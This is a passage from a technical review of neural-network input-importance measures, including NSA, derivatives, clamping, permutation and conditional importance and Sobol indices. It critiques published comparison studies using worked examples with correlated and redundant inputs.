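All four methods rank the inputs correctly in both data sets and in data set 4. In data set 4, the mean derivative and NSA are almost equal, at 0.260 and 0.268 for $X_2$ and −0.648 and −0.643 for $X_3$. The only ranking error in the study occurs in data set 3, where the weight product ranks $X_2$ (3.040) above $X_3$ (1.916). The weight product divides by the output, and a network trained on targets of 0 and 1 can have many outputs close to zero. This probably explains both the error and the standard deviation of 6.277 for one of the dummy inputs of $X_2$.

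The rankings therefore give no reason to prefer NSA to the mean derivative. Montaño and Palmer base their case for NSA on the sizes of the scores in data sets 2 and 3. In data set 2, the NSA scores equal the Phi coefficients between the inputs and the output, which are 0.013, 0.378 and 0.606, while the mean derivative scores differ from them. In data set 3, Cramér's V is 0.066, 0.418 and 0.636. The NSA scores of 0.063, 0.401 and 0.611 are closer to these values than the mean derivative scores of 0.088, 0.764 and 0.942. Montaño and Palmer conclude that NSA is the most suitable method for categorical variables and that the mean derivative is perfectly valid for continuous ones.

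They had published a similar simulation in Spanish with Fernández, which included the growth in error when an input is removed. In its fourth data set, the output was $1.1\,e^{X_3}$ plus noise, with 1 added whenever the binary input $X_2$ was 0. The error grew by 0.132 without $X_2$ and by 0.076 without $X_3$. The three researchers counted this ranking as a mistake, because they had designed $X_3$ to have the greater effect.

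The error-based ranking looks correct for what it measures. $X_3$ moves the output by 1.9 over its full range from 0 to 1, nearly twice as much as $X_2$ does. However, $X_3$ was normally distributed, so most of its values lay near the middle, and its term in the formula has a standard deviation of only about 0.3. If $X_2$ split the cases evenly, its term has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a network makes larger errors when it loses $X_2$ than when it loses $X_3$. NSA ranks $X_3$ first because it measures the change in output across the range, however few cases lie near the ends.

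### Why the scores match Phi

The remaining objections are deductions from Montaño and Palmer's formulas and published figures, not results of an independent test.

The exact agreement with Phi is less impressive than it looks, because for binary variables the two are nearly the same calculation. Let $s_x$ and $s_y$ be the standard deviations of a binary input and a binary target, both coded 0 and 1. The difference in the average target between the two groups is

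$$\bar y(1) - \bar y(0) = \phi\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

where $\phi$ is the Phi coefficient. If both variables split the cases evenly, the standard deviations are equal and the difference is Phi itself. NSA uses the network's outputs instead of the targets, but this hardly matters when the network fits well. Three binary inputs have only eight combinations, and a network with two hidden units has eleven weights and biases, so it can probably come close to the average target for each combination. Its group averages then match those of the data.

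The two indices differ when the splits differ. Suppose 10% of patients smoke and half of all patients have a disease, including 90% of the smokers and 46% of the non-smokers. In a network that reproduces these rates, smoking has an NSA score of 0.44, but Phi is 0.27. The exact match in data set 2 therefore suggests that the simulated variables had equal or nearly equal splits.

Montaño and Palmer call Phi the real value and treat the mean derivative's distance from it as an error. But Phi describes a table of two variables and ignores all the others, while the derivative holds the other inputs fixed. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ were positively correlated, as the design allowed, the Phi and NSA scores for each would include some of the other's effect, but the derivative would not. This could partly explain why the derivative's scores are lower (0.338 against 0.378 and 0.527 against 0.606). The curvature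 of the tanh units could also explain the lower scores, in which case NSA's difference between two real values is the better description.

The near match with Cramér's V depends on how the analyst codes the categories. Montaño and Palmer coded the value 1 as the reference category, which has no dummy input. Under the binary rule, a dummy input's score compares its category with all the other cases together. For $X_3$ in data set 3, the value 2 scored −0.020 and the value 3 scored 0.591, so the absolute values add up to 0.611.

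If the three values are equally common, their comparisons add up to zero, so the comparison for the value 1 would be −0.571. An analyst who chose the value 2 as the reference would have reported an importance of 0.571 + 0.591 = 1.16 for $X_3$, nearly double the original figure, even though the network's predictions and Cramér's V of 0.636 would be the same.

### Only the end groups count

In the formula for the average slope, the distance between neighbouring groups appears once as a divisor and once as a weight, so it cancels. What remains is a sum of changes in the average output from each group to the next, in which all the middle groups drop out:

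$$E(NSA_i) = \frac{\bar y_G - \bar y_1}{\bar x_G - \bar x_1}$$

Montaño and Palmer give this shorter form. In the three-group example above, the score is 1.0 whatever the middle group's average output is. With 30 groups, the score depends on the lowest and highest thirtieths of the cases, and the other 93% affect it only by setting the boundaries of these groups. With 500 training cases, each end group has about 17 members, and chance differences between the two groups in the other inputs can easily change the score. This may be why the irrelevant input in data set 1 scores 0.035 with NSA and 0.005 with the mean derivative.

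An input with a U-shaped effect scores zero if the two ends of the U are equally high. NSA could therefore rate temperature as unimportant in the network for Madrid's electricity demand, where its effect is U-shaped. The mean derivative can also miss such an effect, but the standard deviation of the derivatives reveals it.

A large standard deviation of NSA does not show that an input is irrelevant. Montaño and Palmer interpret the standard deviation as the amount by which the slope oscillates, with larger values indicating a more chaotic or random relation. In data set 1 it was largest for the irrelevant input, at 2.855, but nearly as large, at 2.600, for $X_2$, whose effect is a smooth rising curve. For the U-shaped function $y = 4(x - 0.5)^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, NSA has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.2 with 30 groups. An analyst could not tell from these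 two numbers whether the input determined the output completely or was unrelated to it.

The large values for weak inputs come from dividing by small distances. Cases are crowded in the middle of a normal distribution, so neighbouring groups may have average inputs only 0.01 apart. If their average outputs differ by 0.03 because one group happens to have higher values of $X_3$, the slope between them is 3. These chance differences are larger when the other inputs are stronger. $X_3$ has the smallest standard deviation in data set 1, probably because the cases within each of its groups differ only in the weaker inputs.

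Repeated values cause a related problem. If an input is a patient's number of children, many neighbouring groups will consist entirely of patients with two children. The distance between them is zero, so the slope is undefined.

Montaño and Palmer deal with the U-shape by plotting the group averages next to the two numbers, which they recommend especially where the average slope could mask the underlying relation. The plots for data set 1 show no systematic effect of $X_1$, a slight exponential rise for $X_2$ and a clear S-shape for $X_3$. A U-shape would be just as visible. Plotting works well for an analyst with three inputs, or even thirty, but the need for it means that the score alone isn't a reliable basis for discarding an input.

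The standard deviation of the group averages $\bar y_r$, not divided by any distance, is a better summary. It is 0.30 for the U-shape and would be about 0.05 for an irrelevant input if each group had 17 cases and the output had a standard deviation of 0.2.

Even the plot can hide an effect that depends on another input. Suppose the inputs to the network in the worked example have $x_1$ spread between −1 and +1, with $x_2$ still at +0.5 or −0.5. If each group contains both values of $x_2$ equally often, the hill and the valley in the profiles of $x_1$ cancel, and the group averages form a flat line at zero.

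### The other inputs move too

When the analyst sorts the cases by one input, correlated inputs change along with it. Suppose a network computes $y = x_2$ and doesn't use $x_1$. Both inputs are binary and evenly split, and they agree in 80% of cases. The average output is 0.8 where $x_1$ is 1 and 0.2 where it is 0, so $x_1$ gets an NSA score of 0.6. Clamping or shuffling $x_1$ would correctly show that it has no effect on the network's output.

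Montaño and Palmer's simulation hardly tested this. If the irrelevant input in data set 2 had been correlated with $X_3$ at 0.35, the top of the reported range, its NSA score would have been about 0.2 unless another correlation offset it. The actual score was 0.013, so the two inputs were probably almost uncorrelated. Montaño and Palmer leave the effect of correlation between inputs, and tests on real data, to future work.

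However, because NSA leaves the other inputs alone, every output in a group average belongs to a real case. The network therefore never has to extrapolate, whereas clamping and profiles may require it to. NSA also needs only one pass through the cases and uses no targets or derivatives, so it can be applied to any model that makes predictions.

### How much the score depends on the network

Because NSA uses only outputs for real cases, two networks that make the same predictions on the data get the same scores. The one-unit network $y = 0.959\tanh(x_2)$ scores 0 and 0.886, as the worked network does. Derivatives and clamping gave different results for the two networks.

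This probably makes NSA more stable than most alternatives when an analyst retrains a network. De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, show how serious the instability can be. They used a survey in which 858 bus passengers in Granada rated twelve aspects of the service. They trained 1,500 networks, 50 for each of 30 hidden-layer sizes, and chose six hidden units, the size with the lowest average error. The 50 networks of that size differed only in their random starting weights.

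Scores based on derivatives varied so much that any of the twelve aspects could score anywhere from 0 to 100%. The profile method was steadier for some inputs, and it always gave frequency of service a score above 70%. De Oña and Garrido recommend averaging each input's score over the whole set of networks. They describe NSA in their literature review but tested four other methods: profiles, added noise, the connection-weight sum and derivatives. Their results are a reason to distrust any comparison based on one selected network per data set, including the derivative scores in Montaño and Palmer's simulation.

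The drawback of this stability is that, when a network fits well, NSA scores reveal little about how it arrives at its predictions. An analyst could calculate almost the same scores from the targets without training a network. The scores are still useful for describing how the output varies with each input in the data. But they can't tell an auditor whether a bank's network uses postcodes, because a network that used only income would also show different average outputs for rich and poor districts.

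*Sensitivity Analysis Applied to Artificial Neural Networks for Forecasting Time Series*, a later work from the same group, uses sensitivity analysis to decide which past values a network needs to forecast the number of passengers travelling through the Balearic Islands. The resulting network forecast more accurately than both a network built by the traditional procedure and ARIMA, a standard statistical model for time series. The abstract describes the procedure only as sensitivity analysis, which may not mean slopes between group averages. Past values of a series are also usually correlated, so a score that attributes one input's effect to another could easily favour redundant inputs.

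## Correlated inputs and interactions

When two inputs carry the same information, as in the extreme case where one is a copy of the other, the data don't determine which of them a network should use. Every importance measure must therefore either reflect the arbitrary way one network uses them or divide the credit between them by a rule of its own.

### Two copies of one input

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be identical copies with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, let the target be $y = x_1$, and take the linear network

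$$\hat y = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

Because the copies are always equal, the output equals the target for every value of $a$. The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in three of these networks.

| Measure | Formula | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | $a$ and $1-a$ | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 3 / −2 |
| Clamping at the mean | $a^2$ and $(1-a)^2$ | 0.25 / 0.25 | 1 / 0 | 9 / 4 |
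| Permutation | $2a^2$ and $2(1-a)^2$ | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2 / 0 | 18 / 8 |
| Removal with retraining | 0 and 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Slope on each input alone | 1 and 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The first three measures depend on $a$, which the data do not determine. With $a = 3$, the network computes $3x_1$ and subtracts a term equal to $2x_1$. Clamping $x_1$ leaves only the subtracted term, so the error grows to 9, although predicting the mean for every case would give an error of 1.

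The last two measures don't depend on $a$, but they contradict each other. Each copy scores zero when it is removed and the network is retrained, while the slope gives each copy full credit. Each zero is valid only for removing that copy alone, and an analyst who drops both loses all the information. It is safer to score the copies as a group. Clamping both at their means raises the error by 1 for any $a$, as does removing both and retraining.

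Nearly identical inputs cause almost the same problem. If the correlation is 0.99 instead of 1, only $a = 1$ fits perfectly, but the network with $a = 0.5$ has an error of only 0.005, which a little noise in the target could hide. Gradient descent also learns the split between the two weights about 200 times more slowly than their sum.

### Does clamping rank a property of the data?

Wang and colleagues claim that clamping ranks inputs by a property of the data, because the rankings stay much the same from one network to the next. This reasoning also depends on an unstated assumption that the networks have nothing in common except the data.

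The copies show how the unstated premise can fail. The error has the same derivative with respect to each copy's weight, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step and their difference never changes. For example, weights that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4. In a network with hidden units, the same is true of the two weights into each unit, whatever the number of units, the learning rate or the subset of cases. Changing the things that Wang and colleagues varied would therefore never reveal that the split between the copies is arbitrary. Networks with small starting weights all end up with about equal weights on the copies because the initial difference is small.

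Such an agreement can also determine how the copies rank against other inputs. Suppose a third input, $x_3$, is independent of the copies and also has a variance of 1, and the target is $y = x_1 + 0.7x_3$. Clamping $x_3$ raises the error by 0.49 in every accurate linear network. If the starting weights lie between −0.1 and +0.1, each copy scores between 0.16 and 0.36, so $x_3$ ranks first in all of these networks. But in the equally accurate network with $a = 1$, $x_1$ scores 1 and ranks first. It also ranks first in a network trained without the redundant copy.

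A stable ranking does support the claim if the data contain plenty of cases like the ones that clamping creates, because accurate networks must then give nearly the same outputs for the clamped cases, and so nearly the same scores. The data meet this condition when the inputs vary continuously and independently and there are enough cases. Independence alone isn't enough. In the worked network, the inputs are independent on the four points, but clamping sets $x_1 = 0$, and none of the points has that value.

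If the condition is in doubt, the analyst can search for accurate networks that differ as much as possible, for instance by starting from large weights or by penalising the use of one input. Fisher and colleagues' model class reliance is based on this idea. A ranking that stays the same across such networks is much better evidence about the data than one that stays the same when the number of hidden units changes.

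### Cases the network never saw

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of the same input, all the cases lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Clamping or shuffling $x_1$ alone moves cases off this line, so the network has to extrapolate. A linear network behaves predictably there, but a network with hidden units may not.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of the article by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, measured the damage on simulated data with a known formula:

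$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

Another input, $x_6$, has no effect. Each input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs are independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation parameter is either 0 or 0.9. For each simulation, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 cases and trained a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They ranked the inputs by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations.

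With independent inputs, all three models ranked the inputs in the order of their coefficients. With the correlation at 0.9, the forests and the neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear regressions kept the correct order, so the error requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model.

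A smaller simulation shows how it arises. The target was $x_1$ plus noise, and an irrelevant input $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The 200 cases lay close to a diagonal, leaving two empty corners where one input is high and the other low. In those corners, the forests' predictions also varied with $x_2$, because each tree bases its predictions there on cases from one end of the diagonal or the other. The predictions of 100 neural networks differed much more from one another in the corners than along the diagonal. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many cases into the corners, so the irrelevant input gets a positive score.

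The size of this error depends on how the trained model extrapolates. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input simulation and found that the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose only in the random forests. In the neural networks, they stayed close to the scores for independent inputs. The networks' mean squared error on new cases was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so they had probably learned a nearly linear function that stays accurate in the empty corners.

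More data can also reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant correlated inputs. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), the target depended on the square of one input, and a second input was correlated with the first but irrelevant. All the models tested relied less on the second input as the sample grew. The paper still advises against free shuffling on real data, where samples are finite.

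An impossibly large score is one sign of extrapolation. If a model is accurate and its inputs are independent, shuffling one input can't raise the mean squared error by much more than twice the variance of the target. For the copies this limit is 2, and the network with $a = 3$ gives a score of 18. Borgonovo and colleagues found a similar case in data on 506 Boston districts. The house values had a variance of 84.3, so the limit was about 169. In a linear regression with interaction terms, the share of land zoned for large plots scored about 220. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the score fell to 0.72. *TRIP* (2025) offers a formal test for scores that extrapolation has inflated.

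### Conditional importance

One way to avoid this extrapolation is to replace an input's value with one that fits the other inputs of the same case. The resulting increase in error is the conditional permutation importance, which Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests in 2008. One way to calculate it is to shuffle the input only among cases whose other inputs are similar. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* points out that with many other inputs, these groups have to include less similar cases to be large enough, so the model has to extrapolate again.

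Another way is to predict the input from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. For example, the analyst could predict children's weights from their ages and give each child another child's deviation. This assumes that the errors don't depend on the other inputs. If they do, a two-year-old might be given a teenager's deviation of 15 kilograms above average, which is impossible at that age. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that the assumption holds if the inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore use each input's quantiles to convert it to a normal scale, shuffle the errors on that scale and convert the results back. The new values always stay within the input's observed range. If the converted inputs are jointly normal, the new cases also follow the same distribution as the real ones.

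Conditional importance avoids most of the extrapolation, but it also measures something else. In a linear regression, free shuffling gives an input with slope $\beta_j$ a score of $2\beta_j^2$ times its variance. Hooker and Mentch show that the expected conditional score per case is

$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_j)$$

where $\delta_j$ is the part of input $j$ that the other inputs can't predict. Removing the input and retraining gives half the conditional score. With only two inputs and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of $\delta_j$ is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the input, so at a correlation of 0.9 the conditional score is 19% of the free one. For the copies it is zero. Conditional importance is thus a measure of what an input adds to the others.

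In the ten-input simulation, Hooker and Mentch compared conditional replacement with three methods that retrain the model. All four ranked the inputs in the same order, up to random variation, in forests, neural networks and linear models, and all ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower when these two were correlated. On real data about hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The data also include how warm it feels, which is probably why the new forest could predict well without the temperature.

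The two studies of the ten-input formula judge importance scores by different standards. Hooker and Mentch compare the permutation ranks with the coefficients, by which $x_1$ and $x_3$ should be equally important at any correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues take the conditional score of the true formula as the ground truth. That score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for $x_1$ when the correlation rises to 0.9, which puts $x_1$ below $x_7$ even though its coefficient is twice that of $x_7$.

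A linear regression that has recovered the formula makes no extrapolation error, yet its free permutation score for $x_1$ is still about five times this ground truth. A gap between free and conditional scores therefore does not by itself prove extrapolation error. In the neural network for the Boston data, access to highways scored about four times as high with free shuffling as with restricted shuffling, but some of that difference may arise because the two methods define importance differently.

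Like retraining, conditional importance is a poor choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's network uses postcodes. If the data also include a district name that determines the postcode, the method can only replace each postcode with itself. The postcode then scores zero, even if it determines the network's decision on every application.

### Interactions and shares of the variance

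Interactions between inputs also make it hard to give each input one number. Sobol indices handle them by dividing up the variance of the output. Ilya Sobol introduced the indices in 1993, and they became a standard tool for studying computer simulations. The first-order index $S_i$ and the total index $T_i$ of an input are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad T_i = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

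where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the inputs except input $i$. To get $S_i$, we average the output at each value of the input and see how much these averages vary. To get $T_i$, we hold all the other inputs fixed and see how much the output still varies.

Suppose carriers of a gene variant improve with a drug and decline without it, while the drug does nothing for anyone else:

| Change in health | Drug | No drug |
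|---|---|---|
| Carrier | +2 | −2 |
| Non-carrier | 0 | 0 |

If the four groups are equally large, the variance is 2. The average change is +1 with the drug and −1 without it, so the drug's first-order index is 1/2. Carriers and non-carriers both average 0, so the gene's first-order index is 0. But the change still depends on the gene, with a variance of 1, both among people who take the drug and among those who don't. The gene's total index is therefore 1/2, and the drug's is 1.

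These numbers come from a decomposition of the function into separate effects:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$$

The term $f_0$ is the average output, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the departures from that average for each input alone, and $f_{12}$, the interaction, is the remainder. If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. In the example, the drug contributes a variance of 1, the gene 0 and the interaction 1. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each counts the interaction in full.

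Several measures from the neural network literature estimate these indices. The squared standard deviation of group averages, divided by the variance of the output, estimates the first-order index. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, when the inputs are independent, an input's permutation importance in a perfectly accurate model, measured by squared error, is twice its total index times the variance of the output. Removal with ideal retraining gives half this quantity.

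Measures based on derivatives give an upper bound on the total index under suitable assumptions, according to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of explainable AI and sensitivity analysis. For normally distributed inputs, an input's contribution to the variance can't exceed its own variance times its mean squared slope. In the simulated formula $Y = X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus noise, the bound for $X_1$ is 4 and its actual contribution is 2. For $X_2$, whose effect is linear, both are 0.25. The bound can fail for binary inputs, as in the saturated network $y = \tanh(10x_1) + 0.1x_2$, where $x_1$ has practically no slope but accounts for 99% of the variance.

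The worked network shows the opposite problem. On its four points the inputs are independent, and both indices are 1 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_1$, yet the root mean square sensitivity to $x_1$ is 1.21. The indices depend only on outputs at values that occur in the data, and the output is the same at $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_1 = +0.5$. These values lie on the steep, opposite sides of the hill or valley in the $x_1$ profile. If we spread both inputs evenly between −1 and +1, the total index of $x_1$ rises to 0.22 while its first-order index stays at 0, so all of its influence is then through interaction with $x_2$.

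### Which measure for which question

The Sobol' decomposition breaks down when the inputs depend on one another. If two inputs are identical copies and each predicts the target perfectly by itself, both first-order indices are 1. Both total indices are 0, because neither copy adds information once the other is known. With independent inputs, the total index can never be smaller than the first-order one. Calculating the interaction's share by subtraction gives $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ for a network that has no interaction. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) confirms that, in general, the shares still add up to 1, but some can be negative, and then they no longer measure importance.

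Researchers now mostly accept that no single measure can replace the others, and they try to specify what each one is for. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) recommend defining the quantity of interest before choosing how to estimate it. They use the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. Someone who wants to know what each input contributes uniquely should discount both for the overlap, but someone who only wants useful predictors should not, since either input helps predict the price. Verdinelli and Wasserman, by contrast, had proposed as an axiom that correlation between the inputs should never affect importance.

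Reyero Lobo and colleagues require only that an input's score be zero if and only if the input adds no information about the target once the other inputs are known. Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all subsets of the others, fail this requirement because they can be nonzero for an irrelevant input merely correlated with a relevant one.

The two copies satisfy the condition for a score of zero, so both would count as unimportant under the rule, although together they determine the target. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated inputs or choosing one representative from each group beforehand. That works for exact copies, but with near copies the analyst still has to decide how similar two inputs must be to count as one.

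Papers disagree in the same way about particular measures. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) criticises permutation importance because an input's score need not shrink as its correlation with another input approaches 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* instead criticises conditional permutation and the total index because they can substantially underestimate the importance of strongly correlated inputs. It proposes a measure based on the effects of small steps along an input, averaged over real cases with similar values, so that the network is evaluated close to the data. Borgonovo and colleagues tested their own index based on such steps in the ten-input simulation, and it rated $x_1$ and $x_2$ as highly as $x_3$ even at a correlation of 0.9, which matches the coefficients but not their ground truth. When inputs are exact copies, scores based on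 small steps would still depend on $a$.

Sobol indices are easiest to interpret when the analyst controls the inputs. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) scores the decisions in a data analysis by how much they change its result. Its two scores, divided by the variance of the results, are the first-order and total Sobol indices. The paper also shows that permutation importance reduces to these scores if a model exactly reproduces the result of every combination of decisions. Running every combination equally often makes the decisions independent and leaves no gaps where a model would have to extrapolate.

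## Comparisons of the measures with one another and with known answers

Several measures may fit an analyst's definition of "important", and researchers have compared them to find out which work best. A comparison can test whether different measures agree, whether a measure ranks the inputs the same way each time the researcher retrains the network, or whether it recovers a true ranking that the researcher knows because they generated the data.

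Agreement between measures is weak evidence that their ranking is correct. On the four cases of the worked network, Garson's measure, the root mean square sensitivity, clamping at the mean and added noise all rank $x_1$ first, although the output is the same for both values that $x_1$ takes. Stability is desirable but doesn't make a ranking correct either, since listing the inputs alphabetically gives the same ranking every time.

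The strongest test of a measure is whether it recovers a known answer, but even when the formula behind the data is known exactly, the researcher still has to decide which ranking counts as true. In Horel and Giesecke's simulation with eight inputs, $X_1$ had the steepest slopes but ranked fifth by the increase in error. A method that ranked $X_1$ first would therefore agree with the ranking by slope but not with the ranking by error.

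### Seven methods on trout data

In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*. Their network predicted the density of brown trout redds, the nests that trout dig in gravel for their eggs, from features of the habitat. The table ranks the methods from best to worst in their judgement, with ties where they drew no distinction.

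| Method | What the analyst does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Partial derivatives | calculates the slope of the output for each input | most useful, with the most complete results |
| Profile | moves one input through its range with the others fixed | second, because it shows the shape of each effect |
| Perturbation | disturbs one input at a time | good ranking, but unstable |
| Weights | combines the connection weights | good ranking, but unstable |
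| Improved stepwise (a) | deletes an input and its weights from the trained network | contributions "not sufficiently expressed" |
| Improved stepwise (b) | fixes an input at its mean in the trained network | exactly the same result as (a) |
| Classical stepwise | adds or removes inputs one at a time and records the change in error | poorest results |

The two improved stepwise methods gave identical results, as expected if the inputs were standardised, because the methods are then the same calculation. One deletes an input's weights, which has the same effect as setting the input to zero. The other sets the input to its mean, which is zero for a standardised input.

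Method (b) is the clamping technique, which Wang, Jones and Partridge had recommended three years earlier. It came near the bottom in the trout study, apparently because its scores differed too little between inputs, not because it ranked them in the wrong order.

The poor results of classical stepwise selection are less surprising. Pizarroso and colleagues point out that the method's results can depend on the order in which the analyst adds or removes inputs and on the starting conditions of each new network. Inputs that overlap, as the depth and speed of a stream often do, would make this worse.

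Gevrey and colleagues preferred derivatives mainly because they provide both a ranking of the inputs and a plot of how each input's effect changes along its range, whereas clamping gives one number per input. This is a sensible reason to prefer derivatives, but it isn't evidence that they are more accurate. Nobody knows the true ranking of the habitat variables, so the researchers could test the methods only for agreement, stability and usefulness.

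### Simulated data with a known order

Olden, Joy and Death (2004) raised this objection in the same journal a year later, in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. They repeated the comparison using Monte Carlo simulations of data with numerical relationships they had defined, and measured how similar each method's ranking of the inputs was to the true one.

The connection-weight sum had an average similarity of 0.92, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs or none at all. Garson's measure did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other.

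How far this result carries over to other data depends on whether the simulated relationships were linear. In their abstract, Olden and colleagues describe them only as "defined" and known. If they were linear, and the inputs were independent and on the same scale, ranking the inputs by slope, by share of the variance or by the growth in error after removal would give the same order, so the true ranking would not be in dispute. But the connection-weight sum is exact for a linear network, and its main weakness, the cancelling of opposite effects, can't show up in such a test.

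Two small networks show how the choice of function can decide the result. The first is the worked network with its input weights divided by 10 and its output weights multiplied by 10:

$$y = 10\tanh(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2) - 10\tanh(0.2x_1 - 0.1x_2)$$

For inputs between −1 and +1, both units stay on the nearly straight part of their curves, and the output is within 5% of $2x_2$. The second network has three ReLU units:

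$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(-x_1) + 0.1\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$$

If $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and +1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, then $x_1$ accounts for 99% of the variance of the function $|x_1| + 0.1x_2$.

| Network | More important input | Connection-weight sum ($x_1$ / $x_2$) | Garson, weighted ($x_1$ / $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | $x_2$ | 0 / 2 | 67% / 33% |
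| Absolute value | $x_1$ | 0 / 0.1 | 95% / 5% |

Olden's connection-weight sum gives the correct answer for the first network but not the second, and Garson's measure gives the correct answer only for the second. A simulation with mostly monotonic, nearly linear effects would therefore favour Olden's measure, while one with many U-shaped effects could favour Garson's.

This may explain why a later simulation had the opposite result, with Garson's measure doing better than the connection-weight sum on every sample. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, designed the simulation to avoid methodological shortcomings that he argues most earlier systematic comparisons shared. The paper's full title refers to a "nonlinear regression function", so curved effects, which can make a signed sum cancel, probably played a larger part in his simulation.

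The two studies may also have tested different versions of Garson's measure. Some researchers cite Olden's 2004 paper for the unweighted formula. If Olden and colleagues tested that version, their result provides little evidence about the weighted one.

Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, simulated data sets with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, where collinear means that the inputs are strongly correlated. Their own method randomises the inputs of the trained network one at a time and measures how much each contributes to the network's predictive ability, so it is closely related to permutation importance. It ranked the inputs correctly on all the data sets and did as well as or better than the connection-weight sum.

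The success on collinear data is encouraging, but Hooker and Mentch's results at a correlation of 0.9 suggest that it may not extend to stronger correlations or more flexible networks.

### The hard part is the irrelevant input

A more recent test with a known order suggests that methods based on slopes can rank the relevant inputs correctly but still misjudge one that has no effect. Dietl, Kasneci and colleagues (2020), in *PLAY*, generated 1,000 cases with five normally distributed inputs and two classes. The probability of the positive class depended linearly on the inputs, with coefficients of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. They trained a network with five logistic hidden units and applied three methods to it:

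- LICON multiplies the weights by the activation slopes from layer to layer, much like the chain rule for sensitivities.
- GSA moves one input through six evenly spaced values while the others keep the values of a real case, and summarises how the output changes.
- PLAY applies LICON at each of these six values and averages the results.

All three methods put the four relevant inputs in the right order. But LICON gave the irrelevant input an incorrect score, with a variance of 10.7 between cases, compared with at most about 0.15 for the relevant inputs. The PLAY scores were 0.908, 0.903, 0.685 and 0.479 for the relevant inputs and −1 for the irrelevant one. Dietl and colleagues call this order correct because −1 is the lowest score. But it is also the largest in absolute value, so an analyst who used absolute values to find the inputs that affect the output most would rank the irrelevant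 one first.

Dietl and colleagues also compared the sizes of the scores with the coefficients, which they describe as correlations between each input and the output. If the inputs were independent, the coefficients can't be correlations, because the squared correlations of independent inputs with one output add up to at most 1, and the squares of these coefficients add up to 1.2. With two classes, the strongest input could have a correlation of at most 0.58. The coefficients are a fair standard for the order of the inputs but not for the sizes of the scores.

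For a real data set on German credit applications, Dietl and colleagues used the coefficients of a linear regression as the expected values. This tests agreement with a linear model, which is an odd standard for methods meant to explain nonlinear ones. When LICON or PLAY departed from the regression, they often found the departure reasonable, for example because a second person on a loan lowers the bank's risk. They had no such explanation for GSA, which made almost all the influences negative. GSA may well have been wrong, but with 20 inputs and no known truth, it is easy to explain almost any sign.

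### Linear correlation as a rival

Most of these studies compared the measures with other methods for interpreting networks. In a 2000 conference paper, Wang and colleagues also included simpler methods. They compared clamping and a decision-tree ranking with the weight product, automatic relevance determination, linear correlation and a random choice of inputs. The task was to find the inputs that contribute most to predicting a category, such as the features that help identify a written character.

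A decision tree predicts a category by testing one input at a time, and the algorithm that builds it chooses each test by how well it separates the categories. These choices provide a ranking of the inputs without any neural network.

Automatic relevance determination is a Bayesian method that acts during training. It adds a penalty on large weights to the error, with a separate strength $\alpha_i$ for each input:

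$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_{ij}^2$$

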